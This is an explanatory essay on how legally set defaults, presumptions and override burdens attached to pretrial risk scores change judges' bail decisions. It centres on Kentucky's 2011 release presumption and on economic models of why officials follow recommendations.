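# Defaults, presumptions and override burdens in decisions made with risk scores

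## What it means to make a risk score presumptive

A risk score is a number or level (low, moderate, high) that predicts how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or get arrested again. Judges, immigration officers and parole boards in the United States see such a score when they make many of their decisions. A legislature, court or agency sets the rule for what they should do with the score, and can change that rule without changing the score itself. Making a score presumptive changes the rule so that a given score leads to a given outcome unless the official states grounds for departing from it.

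### Prediction, recommendation, decision

In Kentucky, a bail decision usually takes one phone call. After police book someone into jail, a pretrial officer (a court employee) interviews the person, calculates a risk score and calls a judge within 24 hours. For *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) listened to eight sample calls. The officer gives the defendant's name, age and charges, the risk information, and the police report's account of the incident. The defendant is not on the line, and the judge decides within a few minutes.

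From March 2011 to mid-2013 the score came from a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A hypothetical defendant with another case pending (7 points), an earlier misdemeanor conviction (2) and no verified local address (2) would score 11 out of a possible 24. Scores from 6 to 13 counted as moderate. The judge heard only "moderate", which ranked the defendant between the low and high groups but gave no probability.

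The judge must decide bail, the conditions a person must meet to leave jail while the case is pending. Under money bail the condition is a payment, and someone who cannot pay stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Release without money bail, which some studies call lenient bail, requires no payment. Historically, bail served only to prevent failure to appear (missing a required court date), as the New Jersey Appellate Division recounted in *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017). It now also serves to protect the public.

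"Moderate risk" is a prediction. "Release this person without money bail" is a recommendation, an action that somebody has attached to the prediction. The judge's order is the decision. People often call both the prediction and the recommendation "the algorithm", but the recommendation also depends on how many missed court dates a state should accept in exchange for fewer people in jail, and no amount of data on missed court dates can settle that.

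The Public Safety Assessment, used in more than 40 counties, turns nine facts about a person's age, charge and record into two scores from one to six, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal activity. Advancing Pretrial's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* explains that the tool itself recommends neither release nor any condition of release; local policymakers write a grid that does. For someone who scores four on both scales, the Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* translates the scores as 73 percent likely to appear and 68 percent likely to stay arrest-free, and assigns Level 1, the lowest of three. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* assigns the same scores to Level 4 of five. The two sets of levels need not correspond, but neither placement could have been derived from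 the scores alone. New Orleans also labels its cells "risk levels", which makes a local policy choice look like a measurement. Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) is more open about the origin of a later New Orleans grid, which it credits to the court's own judges and local stakeholders.

The recommendation can be against release even when the predicted risk is low. The defendant in the New Jersey case, a twenty-year-old charged with attempted sexual assault of a child, had the lowest possible score for failure to appear, the second lowest for new crime, and no warning flag for violence. His report still read "Release Not Recommended". Training slides from the tool's developers listed sexual assault among the charges for which detention would usually be the right recommendation whatever the scores, but the New Jersey Appellate Division lacked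 the information to determine whether this explained his report. The Alaska Statutes (2022) explicitly require a pretrial officer to weigh other factors along with the risk rating before making a recommendation.

### Four arrangements, and where a presumption falls

Albright sets out four ways of combining a score with an official, from least to most reliant on the score:

1. The official sees no score.
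2. The official sees the score and nothing else.
3. The official sees the score together with a recommendation.
4. A rule turns the score into an outcome and the official has no say.

Much of the excitement about risk scores comes from comparing the first arrangement with the fourth. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Albright cites, estimated that letting a predictive algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42 percent with no rise in crime. Few places have done that. Most reforms introduce a score and a recommendation together and leave the final decision to the judge, so their results mix the effect of new information with the effect of a new rule. Comparing the second arrangement with the third is more useful for studying the effect of the rule, because the official has the same information in both.

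An automatic rule belongs at the fourth position. Alaska had one for some cases, according to a statement supporting House Bill 335 in the Alaska Legislature. In those cases, the risk score alone determined whether a defendant was released on a promise to return. The bill proposed giving judges the score as information instead, which would move these cases back to the second position. A state can use several arrangements at once. The Juneau Empire's *Goodbye bail* reported that under Alaska's new system, a low score could mean release with hardly any conditions for a misdemeanor but no release at all for a major felony.

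An overridable presumption lies somewhere between the third position and the fourth, and the wording of the law doesn't reliably show where. The release presumption Kentucky added to an existing risk score in 2011 is worded like a command. Under *Pretrial release and bail options* in the Kentucky Revised Statutes, the court "shall order the defendant released" if the risks are low. In practice, the presumption was much closer to a recommendation than to a rule because, as Albright reports, a judge could set it aside by saying a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk".

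"Presumptive" is also used loosely. Advancing Pretrial's *Promoting Success* describes the cells of its grid as "presumptive levels of pretrial release", although a cell has no legal force unless a law gives it force. By contrast, the New Jersey Appellate Division held that a recommendation to detain does not create a presumption that the defendant must overcome. The trial judge must consider the recommendation and may, but need not, treat it as enough evidence for detention.

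*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives the usual reason for allowing overrides, which is that data contain errors and some cases have unusual facts that make the rule unreliable. The New Jersey defendant is a fair example because his scores left out his juvenile record, which included three years of confinement, and a person in confinement has little opportunity to miss a court date.

### What an override costs

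An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation or presumption, and the override burden is whatever makes that departure harder for the official. Two laws can both "require reasons" and impose very different burdens, so it helps to specify what the official must say, in what form, to whom, and by what standard, who reviews it, and whether the burden applies to departures in one direction or both.

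Kentucky's phone call is about as light as a burden gets, because the judge only has to say a phrase to a court employee who has no power over the judge. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2021) requires a judge who departs from the recommendation when setting the terms of release to explain why in the release document, where the prosecutor, the defendant and any later court can read the explanation.

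Standards for overriding a default vary just as much. Kentucky's general default is release on a promise to appear or on a bond that requires no upfront payment. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Release on personal recognizance or unsecured bail bond* lets a judge depart from that default on deciding "in the exercise of its discretion" that such a release will not reasonably assure appearance, which requires little more than an opinion. New Jersey also starts from release for most charges, but the prosecutor must show by clear and convincing evidence that no set of conditions would be enough, meaning that the claim must be highly probable. For murder and other charges that carry life imprisonment, the default is detention, and the defendant can rebut it by showing that some set of conditions would more likely than not be enough. These New Jersey presumptions depend on the charge, while the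 score enters separately through the recommendation.

The requirement to give written reasons has force because appeal courts review them. New Jersey's appeal judges normally defer to the trial judge on bail, but not when the decision lacks adequate reasons. The trial judge had released the twenty-year-old against the recommendation without explaining why in writing, so the appeal court ordered a written statement. The judge provided one two days later but did not mention the recommendation, and the appeal court eventually sent the whole matter back for reconsideration. A judge who has been through that may well think about it the next time, though this is a guess that one case cannot test.

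It is easy to overlook the direction of an override burden, meaning which decision it makes harder. For certain drug charges, the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) require a judge who denies release to give reasons in a written order, but the same provision doesn't require this of a judge who grants release. New Jersey is harder to classify because every detention order there needs written findings and reasons, whatever the recommendation was, under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2023). A judge facing a recommendation to detain therefore has to write something whether they detain or release the defendant, and the order that takes the least work is a release on the recommended terms. Appeal rights also favor release, since a defendant can appeal against detention as of right, while the prosecution needs the court's permission to appeal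 against a release.

### How to tell whether the rule did anything

No state assigns its presumptions at random, so most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a change that researchers did not make gives some cases a new rule and leaves comparable cases without it. For example, suppose a state adds a presumption of release without money bail for everyone who scores below 14 (an invented cutoff).

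| Share released without money bail | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores below 14 | 40% | 58% | +18 points |
| All scores of 14 and above | 15% | 18% | +3 points |
| Score of exactly 13 | 24% | 37% | +13 points |
| Score of exactly 14 | 18% | 20% | +2 points |

Release rose by 18 points among people the presumption covers (the top row). It also rose by 3 points among high scorers, whom the presumption does not cover, so something else, perhaps a crowded jail, also affected release. A difference-in-differences study subtracts the second change from the first and attributes the remaining 15 points to the presumption. This estimate depends on the assumption that release rates in both groups would have moved in parallel without the presumption, so researchers check whether they did so in the months before it took effect.

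Regression discontinuity compares cases just below and just above the cut-off. After the change, people with a score of 13 go free without money bail 17 points more often than people with a score of 14, and since the two groups are nearly alike, the jump probably comes from whatever changes at 14. The trouble is that several things may change there. If 13 is "moderate" and 14 is "high", the label alone gives a judge a reason to treat them differently, and in the invented state a gap of 6 points existed before anyone wrote a presumption. Difference-in-discontinuities takes the later jump minus the earlier one, 17 minus 6, and arrives at 11 points. (Real studies fit trends through many scores on each side instead of relying on two.)

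The 15 and the 11 don't contradict each other, because the first is an average over everyone below the cut-off and the second applies only to people right next to it. Neither method can separate the effect of the presumption from that of another change that arrives on the same day and affects the same people. For example, a law might create a presumption and also require judges to look at scores that some of them had been ignoring, in which case the estimate would combine both effects. Some studies report changes in percentage points and others in percent, and a rise of 15 percentage points from a base of 40 percent is a rise of 37.5 percent.

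### Why the override rate is a poor measure of influence

The override rate, the share of recommendations of a given kind that officials depart from, is usually the easiest number to get, but a presumption can change decisions even when that rate is high. In the invented state, judges still withhold release without money bail from 42 percent of the people the presumption covers after the change. By the difference-in-differences estimate, the presumption still led to release without money bail for 15 more people in every 100.

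If the state drew its line at 4 instead of 14, and judges were already releasing 95 percent of the people below it, the override rate would be only 5 percent even though the presumption had changed nothing. An agency could also lower its override rate by rewriting its recommendations to match what its officers already do.

Kentucky shows how much the choice of cut-off can matter. In Albright's data, 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate, but judges granted release without money bail in only 32 percent of cases before the presumption took effect. A recommendation meant to match existing practice would have covered scores below 4. The legislature's recommendation covered scores below 14, so many overrides were almost certain, however seriously judges took the law. With the same predictions, a cut-off of 2 would have encouraged judges to set money bail more often.

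Laboratory studies can avoid the problem by recording what people think before they see the advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judges, describes one experiment in which participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Courts almost never have a record of what a judge thought before seeing the score. The nearest substitute is a comparison group to which the rule did not apply.

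Even a well-measured change in decisions doesn't show how much the change affected people. A defendant who would have paid bail within hours saves some money if released without it, but gains little liberty. For the man in Fayette County, the same decision could have meant 83 days at home. If the score stays the same, how much does the rule around it change decisions, and how much do those changes affect what happens to people?

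## How a default changes a decision without new information

When a law recommends release for all moderate-risk defendants, a judge who already knows that a defendant is moderate risk learns nothing new about that defendant. If the judge then releases more of these defendants, the law has probably changed something other than the prediction. Two economic models explain the change by the consequences an official faces for a mistake. The judge might also be saving effort, trusting whoever wrote the recommendation, or simply obeying it.

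### Cover for a visible mistake

Albright models a judge who chooses between money bail and release without it. The model counts only damage to the judge's reputation, which either choice can cause. Money bail can lead to detention if the defendant can't pay, and release without it can lead to misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The model therefore ignores misconduct by someone who paid bail, because it makes the judge's strictness look justified.

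The judge picks whichever option has the lower expected cost, and so requires money bail when

*chance of misconduct > (chance of detention × cost of detention) / cost of misconduct*

The right-hand side is the judge's threshold. Anyone whose chance of misconduct is above it has to pay.

A law can also recommend releasing everyone at low or moderate risk without money bail. If the recommendation only conveys the risk level, a judge who already knew that level should decide as before. But it may also protect the judge from blame, because after a bad outcome the judge can point out that the legislature set the policy. The judge then has less to lose from a defendant's misconduct and accepts a higher risk before requiring money bail, so some defendants who would have had to pay are released without paying. Neither explanation predicts a change for high-risk defendants, because the law recommends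 nothing for them. In Kentucky, release without money bail rose among low- and moderate-risk defendants after the 2011 law, as the protection-from-blame explanation predicts.

The direct evidence in Albright that recommendations give judges cover is anecdotal. Judges in New York City reportedly kept saying in court that they released people only because the law required it. This is weak evidence about recommendations, because a judge who is legally required to release someone has made no decision that needs defending. A Milwaukee case is more relevant, though it concerns a prosecutor and a departure towards leniency. After someone out on low bail committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

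### Adding a cost for the override itself

Albright's model has no separate cost for overriding, which suits a system where the judge only has to say a few words on the phone. A rule that demands a form or a supervisor's signature adds a cost that the judge pays whatever the defendant does afterwards. If we call that cost k, a judge facing a release recommendation requires money bail when

*chance of misconduct > (chance of detention × cost of detention + k) / cost of misconduct*

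As an illustration with invented numbers, let the chance of detention be 0.4 and its cost 1.

| What the recommendation does | Cost of misconduct | k | Threshold for money bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Adds an override cost | 4 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Gives cover | 2.5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

Suppose a defendant has a 15 percent chance of misconduct. With no recommendation, release has an expected cost of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 and money bail costs 0.40, so the judge requires money bail. The override cost raises the cost of money bail to 0.50, which is still below 0.60, so the decision doesn't change. Cover lowers the expected cost of release to 0.375, and the judge releases the defendant. For a defendant with a 30 percent chance of misconduct, the judge requires money bail in every row.

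Cover alone raises the threshold by 0.06 and the override cost alone raises it by 0.025, but together they raise it by 0.10, more than the sum. The same override form deters more overrides when the judge has less to fear from releasing someone. Release rates alone can't show how much of the rise comes from each, because an override cost of 0.24 with no cover would also put the threshold at 0.16. Neither changes many decisions in a court where few defendants fall between the old threshold and the new one.

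### When officials follow a recommendation too much

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, start from the assumption that an official, such as a judge, and the algorithm's designer both want to avoid detaining people who would have behaved and releasing people who will not. They also agree on how bad each mistake is. The judge has information the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answers questions in court, and the algorithm draws on a large database of past defendants that the judge doesn't have.

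In the model, the official also faces a personal penalty, but only for departing from the recommendation and being wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess call such an official's preferences recommendation-dependent, because the recommendation changes how much the official minds a mistake as well as what the official believes.

Suppose a wrongful detention counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful release as a loss of 3 (these numbers are also invented). If the chance of misconduct is p, the expected loss is 3p from release and 1 − p from detention. These are equal at p = 0.25, so the official releases anyone below 25 percent. Suppose the algorithm then recommends detention, and a wrongful release against that advice counts as a loss of 6 for the official instead of 3. The expected loss from release becomes 6p, and the threshold drops to one in seven, about 14 percent. The official now detains people between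 14 and 25 percent, who would previously have been released. No one who would have been detained is released instead, so the change can only make officials follow the recommendation more often.

This can be excessive. Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 20 percent after taking the recommendation into account. The expected loss to the public is 0.6 from release and 0.8 from detention, so release is better. But the judge, who has a personal stake, counts the loss from release as 1.2 and chooses detention, so whatever the judge learned in the courtroom goes unused. If the algorithm adds little information and the personal loss is large, officials follow a weak signal and ignore a strong one, and the public would be better off if officials had received no recommendation. Without the personal loss, a recommendation that officials interpret correctly can't make decisions worse on average.

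This personal penalty matters most in uncertain cases. An official who is sure how a defendant will behave can't be wrong, so faces no penalty. A flat burden like k applies even when the official is certain, as McLaughlin and Spiess point out in an extension of their model. If the burden of filling in the form to override a detention recommendation were greater than 1 in the example, the official would detain even someone certain to behave.

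The argument that officials follow recommendations too much depends on the assumption that the official and the designer assign the same losses to errors. Legislatures often write release presumptions because they disagree with judges. Suppose judges assign wrongful detention a loss of 1, which gives them a detention threshold of 25 percent, while the legislature assigns it a loss of 2 and would want a threshold of 40 percent. A release recommendation that raises the judge's own loss from wrongful detention to 2 moves the judge's threshold to 40 percent. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that following a recommendation more can improve decisions in such cases. Whether the judge is now too deferential depends on who was right about the loss from wrongful detention, which can't be determined by counting overrides.

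This model is hard to apply to release presumptions because it depends on someone noticing the mistake. A crime by someone released against advice is visible, but when a judge detains someone against advice, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved outside. McLaughlin and Spiess recognize this asymmetry, which implies that fear of scrutiny should make judges follow detention recommendations more closely than release recommendations. Albright's version fits release presumptions better because the judge gets a discount for following the recommendation, and the misconduct that triggers the discount is visible.

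McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest a psychological motive, loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. If an official treats the recommended action as the starting point, a mistake made by departing from it feels like a loss. If losses count double, a detention recommendation would lower the threshold in the example from 25 to 14 percent, and a release recommendation would raise it to 40 percent.

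### Giving fewer recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess propose giving a recommendation less often if officials follow it too readily. For example, if judges are afraid to go against an algorithm's advice to detain, the algorithm should recommend release in some borderline cases where it would otherwise recommend detention. They prove that this helps under certain technical assumptions and when officials have little to lose personally by going against a recommendation.

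Another proposal is to let the algorithm return "don't know" instead of a recommendation. The official then decides without the extra burden a recommendation creates, and still learns that the case is borderline. With this option, the recommendations can always be set so that decisions are at least as good as those the official or the algorithm would make alone.

Some officials treat a risk score as a recommendation, as when a doctor takes a high score to mean "order the test". For these officials, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest hiding the score when it is near the middle. This withholds information from the official, so it helps only if the score was distorting decisions. All of these proposals are theoretical, and the paper does not test them on real officials.

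In their model, if officials already see the full score and share the designer's view of costs, an explicit recommendation can only distort their decisions, so the designer should leave it out. Adding a recommendation to a score that judges already have therefore makes most sense as an attempt to change how they weigh the costs.

### What judges believe a departure costs them

The models assume that judges worry about blame, and interviews support this. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2024) reports interviews with 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44 percent of the judges who handled bail hearings there. Several feared that someone they released would hurt somebody and end up on the news. In one county the judges called this a "rule," named after the local newspaper, which meant not wanting to appear in tomorrow's edition for today's decision. They described no similar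 fear of blame for detaining a person who would have behaved.

A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall gives the clearest account of using a score as cover. When a victim wants someone locked up and Judge Hall intends to set a bond anyway, he sometimes tells the court that the risk assessment and the statute guide him. He admitted that this was partly a justification for an unpopular choice. Esthappan puts more emphasis on judges using scores to legitimize harsh decisions, but Judge Hall was defending a lenient one, as Albright's model describes.

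These judges seem to face almost no consequences for deciding more harshly than a score suggests. Esthappan observed judges opening hearings by saying that a validated assessment guided their decisions. When they disagreed with it, they said "despite" the score and added a brief remark. Judge Garcia interrupted a public defender who was citing a low score and ordered detention because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine. She also described rejecting strict conditions for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack, whose high score came from a long criminal history. Judges therefore depart from scores in both directions, but only lenient departures carry a political risk.

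Judges can also feel more bound by a default than the rules require. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight state judges to think aloud while deciding invented cases with the Public Safety Assessment. All eight already used the tool at work, and the law left every decision to them. One still said, "I've been asked to defer to the PSA", and described following recommendations even when the conditions seemed a lot to ask of the defendant. One of the researchers had attended the training, where the trainers told judges that they kept full discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. The judge had taken a request to help with an evaluation as something close to an order, and so set stricter conditions than the judge would otherwise have chosen.

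By contrast, another of the eight judges claimed never to look at the recommendations when making decisions in court. A third judge tended to follow the recommended conditions when they were close to the judge's own view, for the sake of consistency. With eight judges, Yacoby and colleagues can't show how common any of these attitudes is, but they do show that a judge's formal discretion doesn't reliably indicate how free the judge feels.

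A national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, also suggests that judges follow recommendations for reasons other than agreement. Of the judges surveyed, 63 percent said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79 percent said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. So at least 16 percent usually followed the recommendations without usually agreeing with the scores. Some of them may have reached the same decision on other grounds.

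These are all self-reports, and judges have reasons to play down a tool that could make them look less necessary. Yacoby and colleagues also note that people tend to underestimate how much an algorithm's advice affects them, so a judge who claims to ignore the recommendation may be wrong.

Interviews are also relevant to the proposal to hide middling scores. A judge in Esthappan's study found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, and a judge in Yacoby and colleagues' study accepted the recommendation at the extremes but went back to the individual risk factors for scores of 3, 4 or 5. If most judges do this, hiding the middle scores would lose little information but also remove little distortion.

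### Effort, advice and obedience

A default can also save work. The judges in Esthappan's study said hearings most often lasted about five minutes, and some received the file as the clerk called the case. Judge Brown said that when he had run into court unprepared, he went straight to the score and inferred from it that the prosecutor probably wouldn't ask for detention, which left him one less thing to worry about. This is only one judge, and he was describing a score, not a default. But if a score can replace reading the file, a default could do so even more easily, especially if the judge has to explain any departure from it.

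Judges may also treat the default as expert advice. Albright's test of the information theory assumes that a recommendation gives a judge no information beyond the risk level. But Kentucky's judges heard only "moderate", with no probability attached. A judge who doesn't know whether moderate means a 10 percent or a 30 percent chance of misconduct could reasonably take a release recommendation as a sign that the chance is closer to 10 percent. The judge would then release more people because their estimate of the risk had fallen, even with no change in blame.

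One of Albright's results counts against this reading. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people with misdemeanor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge would already have recognized as low risk. Evidence from interviews with judges is mixed. One judge interviewed by Esthappan thought the data behind a recommendation to release made it more accurate than a judge's gut feeling, while one interviewed by Yacoby and colleagues considered the Public Safety Assessment useless for domestic violence cases.

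Finally, officials may follow a default because a legislature or a superior told them to, even if no one would blame them for departing from it. The judge who felt asked to defer is an example. This motive probably matters more for immigration officers, who work under supervisors, than for judges.

### What data would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | Where the effect should be largest | What would count against it |
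|---|---|---|
| Cover | Judges facing election, charges likely to make the news | An equal effect where nobody could learn of the decision |
| Override cost | Rules that demand more paperwork or approval | No change when only the paperwork changes |
| Loss aversion | Uncertain cases, even in private | No effect once blame and paperwork are gone |
| Saved effort | Busy days, long files | An equal effect on quiet days |
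| Expert advice | Officials who trust the tool and know little else about the case | An equal effect in cases that were already clear |
| Obedience | Commanding language, officials with a superior | An equal effect from the same advice without legal force |

Some obvious comparisons don't help much in explaining why people follow recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess predict that officials with less experience or less information will follow them more, but the same would be true if officials treated the recommendations as expert advice. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite experiments in which people followed an algorithm more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, but that could be due to loss aversion, saved effort, or the pull of the first answer they saw.

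Changes in public attention are more informative. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The arrest gave judges no new facts about the people in front of them and didn't change the law or the paperwork. Most likely, judges saw release as a greater danger to their reputations, though the news may also have made them overestimate the risk defendants posed. Judges departed from the tool's recommendations more often in these periods, so any protection from blame that the recommendations gave was incomplete.

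A court could learn more by randomly varying the report that judges receive. Every version would contain the same score and recommendation, but some would attribute the recommendation to the legislature and others to researchers, and some would require a written sentence for an override. Comparing the versions would separate the effect of the source's authority from the effect of the extra effort. It would still be hard to tell whether judges followed the legislature's recommendation out of obedience or to shift blame, because a judge can shift blame to the legislature only if people accept that it had the authority to tell the judge what to do. To separate these motives, the court would also need to compare cases that the press was likely to report with cases it was likely to ignore.

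## The release presumption Kentucky added to an existing risk score in 2011

In 2011 Kentucky's legislature attached a recommendation to a risk score that judges could already hear, without changing how the score was calculated. Kentucky never varied its reports to judges at random, but this change is nearly as useful to researchers because any shift in bail decisions that followed can't have come from a better prediction. The shift could still have come from judges starting to listen to a prediction they had been ignoring, and most of the disagreement about Kentucky concerns that possibility.

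### The score and the law

Kentucky Pretrial Services, the state agency whose officers phone the judges, built the score by fitting a statistical model to the state's court records. McKay lists the twelve questions and their points, which total 24.

| What adds points | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past twelve months | 2 |
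| Active warrant for failure to appear, or an earlier failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanor | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Earlier failure to appear on a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
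| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 counts as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A pending case alone makes someone moderate risk, while the seriousness of the current charge can add only one point. Someone arrested for a class A felony who has a job, a settled address and no record scores 1.

The legislature passed House Bill 463, a law of about 150 pages, after a decade of growth in the number of people in jail or prison. The law took effect on June 8, 2011. It recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which they and the pretrial officers previously did not have to discuss on their call. Judges could still override the recommendation with only a few spoken words.

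The recommendation covered about 90 percent of cases, a far larger share than judges had been releasing without money bail. The score gives so little weight to the current charge that the recommendation also applied to some people facing serious charges, which is probably one reason judges kept overriding it so often.

### Before and after the law

To study the law, Albright needed a period in which the scoring stayed the same. Kentucky had changed seven of the point values on March 18, 2011, raising a pending case from 5 points to 7, for example, and it switched to the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013. Her data therefore run from March 18, 2011 to June 30, 2013, and the law took effect 82 days into that period. The state's records contained only the risk levels, so she rebuilt each score from its components. She could then distinguish between scores, such as 6 and 13, that had both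 been reported to judges only as "moderate".

The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. This alone could change release rates if it meant that judges saw fewer defendants with minor charges. Albright therefore excluded the offenses that the law had moved to citation, which she identified from a Louisville police document. She kept only first bail decisions by district judges, for defendants with a single case to discuss. About 131,000 cases remained.

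When the law took effect, release without money bail rose abruptly among low- and moderate-risk defendants but barely changed among high-risk defendants. The difference-in-differences estimate in the paper's text is a rise of 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent, an increase of about half. The regression table, based on 142,466 cases, gives slightly higher estimates of 16.0 to 17.2 points, depending on which characteristics the model adjusts for. The text and the table may use different versions of the sample, but the conclusion is much the same.

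Release rates rose at every score from 0 to 13, by between 10 and 20 percentage points. For people who scored 0, the rate rose 14.8 points from a base of 60 percent, a 25 percent increase. For people who scored 13, it rose 10.1 points from a base of 18 percent, a 56 percent increase. People near the cut-off gained less in points but more in percent, so the effect on them looks larger when it is reported in percent.

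A rise at every score fits Albright's cost model, though judges who simply obeyed the law would have produced the same pattern.

### At the cut-off between moderate and high

People who scored 13 got the recommendation and people who scored 14 did not, though their predicted risk was almost the same. After the law, people just below this cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be granted release without money bail than people just above it. Only 16 percent of those who scored 14 were granted such release, so this was a relative increase of about 80 percent.

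The recommendation can't account for the whole jump, because the label changes from "moderate" to "high" at the same cutoff. The share of people with an earlier felony conviction also rises there, from around 40 percent to 60 percent, and judges may react to the conviction itself. Both differences existed before the law, when the jump was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier jump from the later one leaves 6.2 points, about 40 percent of the 16 percent base.

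This is well below the difference-in-differences estimate of 10.1 points for defendants who scored 13, but that method compares them with all high-risk defendants, not only those just above the cut-off. Chance may also explain some of the difference between the two estimates, because the estimate of the jump before the law is imprecise.

### Correcting for judges who had not been hearing the score

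All 6.2 points were due to the recommendation only if judges had heard the risk level in every case before the law. Otherwise, the law also introduced the words "moderate" and "high" into some calls, and some of the 6.2 points came from those words. Court records don't show what the officer and the judge discussed, so Albright had to estimate how often the risk level came up.

She did this at the other cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6. The label changes there from "low" to "moderate", but the recommendation does not, since defendants on both sides had none before the law and all had one after it. Any jump in release should therefore come from the label. The jump was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after. If judges react to a label the same way whenever they hear it, the smaller jump before the law means they heard it less often then, in about 80 percent of cases (7.9/9.9).

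Albright then assumes that the same 80 percent applies at the cut-off between 13 and 14. Let R be the effect of the recommendation there, L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and F the effect of the difference in felony records, all in percentage points. The two jumps are then

*before the law: 0.8 × L + F = 6.5*

*after the law: R + L + F = 12.7*

and subtracting one from the other gives

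*R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L*

R has no single value because there are three unknowns and only two equations, but limits on L narrow the range of R. L can't be negative unless judges are more lenient with people labeled "high", and it can't exceed 6.5/0.8, or 8.1, unless a felony record makes judges more lenient. If neither is true, R lies between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent on the base of 16 percent, which is the paper's main result.

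The range of 4.6 to 6.2 reflects only the uncertainty about how much of the earlier jump came from the label and how much from felony records. It is not a margin of error, because it treats the 6.2, the 6.5 and the 80 percent as exact. The 80 percent is the least certain of these. It is a ratio of two estimates, one of which rests on 82 days of cases, and the 2-point difference between them is not statistically significant. Repeating the calculation with other values in place of 80 percent shows how much the result depends on it.

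| Share of cases in which judges heard the risk level before the law | Smallest possible effect of the recommendation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.2 points |
| 90% | 5.5 points |
| 80% (Albright's estimate) | 4.6 points |
| 70% | 3.4 points |
| 60% | 1.9 points |
| 51% | about 0 |

The largest possible effect is 6.2 points in every row. If judges had heard the risk level in only about half of cases, the labels could account for the entire change at the cut-off, and the recommendation might have had no effect there.

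The true share could be lower than 80 percent. The calculation assumes that a label moves judges by the same amount with or without a recommendation. But the law recommended the same thing for low and moderate risk, which may have led judges to treat the two groups more alike. If hearing "low" instead of "moderate" made a difference of 15.8 points without a recommendation, the 7.9-point jump before the law would mean that judges had heard the label in only half of cases.

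Differences in people's records could mislead in the same direction. If people who scored 6 had worse records than people who scored 5, and this accounted for 5 points of the jump in both periods, the label would account for 2.9 points before the law and 4.9 after, and the share would be 59 percent. But a difference that isn't statistically significant is also compatible with judges having heard the level every time.

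### Defendants whose risk was already obvious

Albright's other check, on people with a misdemeanor charge and a score of zero, doesn't depend on the 80 percent figure. These people make up 7 percent of cases, and their low risk is obvious without the score. If the law had worked only by making judges pay attention to the risk level, decisions about them should not have changed.

After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 15 points from a base of 66 percent. The share of these defendants whom judges either detained or required to post money fell from about a third to about a fifth. Information about risk can't easily explain this change, which is the best evidence from Kentucky that the rule itself changed decisions.

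Albright still measures the change against high-risk defendants, which is a weakness because they have very little in common with people who face a misdemeanor charge and have no record. Without the law, release rates in the two groups might not have moved in parallel. A judge under pressure to relieve a crowded jail would probably start with the easiest cases, raising the release rate in one group and not the other. The rate rose around the date of the law, which makes this explanation less likely, but the legislature passed the law partly because of crowding, so judges may have felt that pressure at about the same time.

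### Did the rule matter more than the score?

The Kentucky results give only limited support to the claim that a rule changes outcomes more than the score does. Release rose by half among the people the law covered, with no change in how the state calculated their risk. But the score also had an effect, which was as large as some of the estimates for the recommendation. At the cut-off between 5 and 6, hearing "low" instead of "moderate" raised release by 9.9 points after the law, compared with 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation at the cut-off between 13 and 14.

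That comparison involves different defendants, so it would be better to compare the label and the recommendation at the same cut-off. Between 13 and 14, the label was worth somewhere from 0 to 8.1 points. By Albright's formula, the two effects are equal if each is worth about 5.2 points. The label mattered more than the recommendation if it was worth more than that, but we can't tell from the data whether it was.

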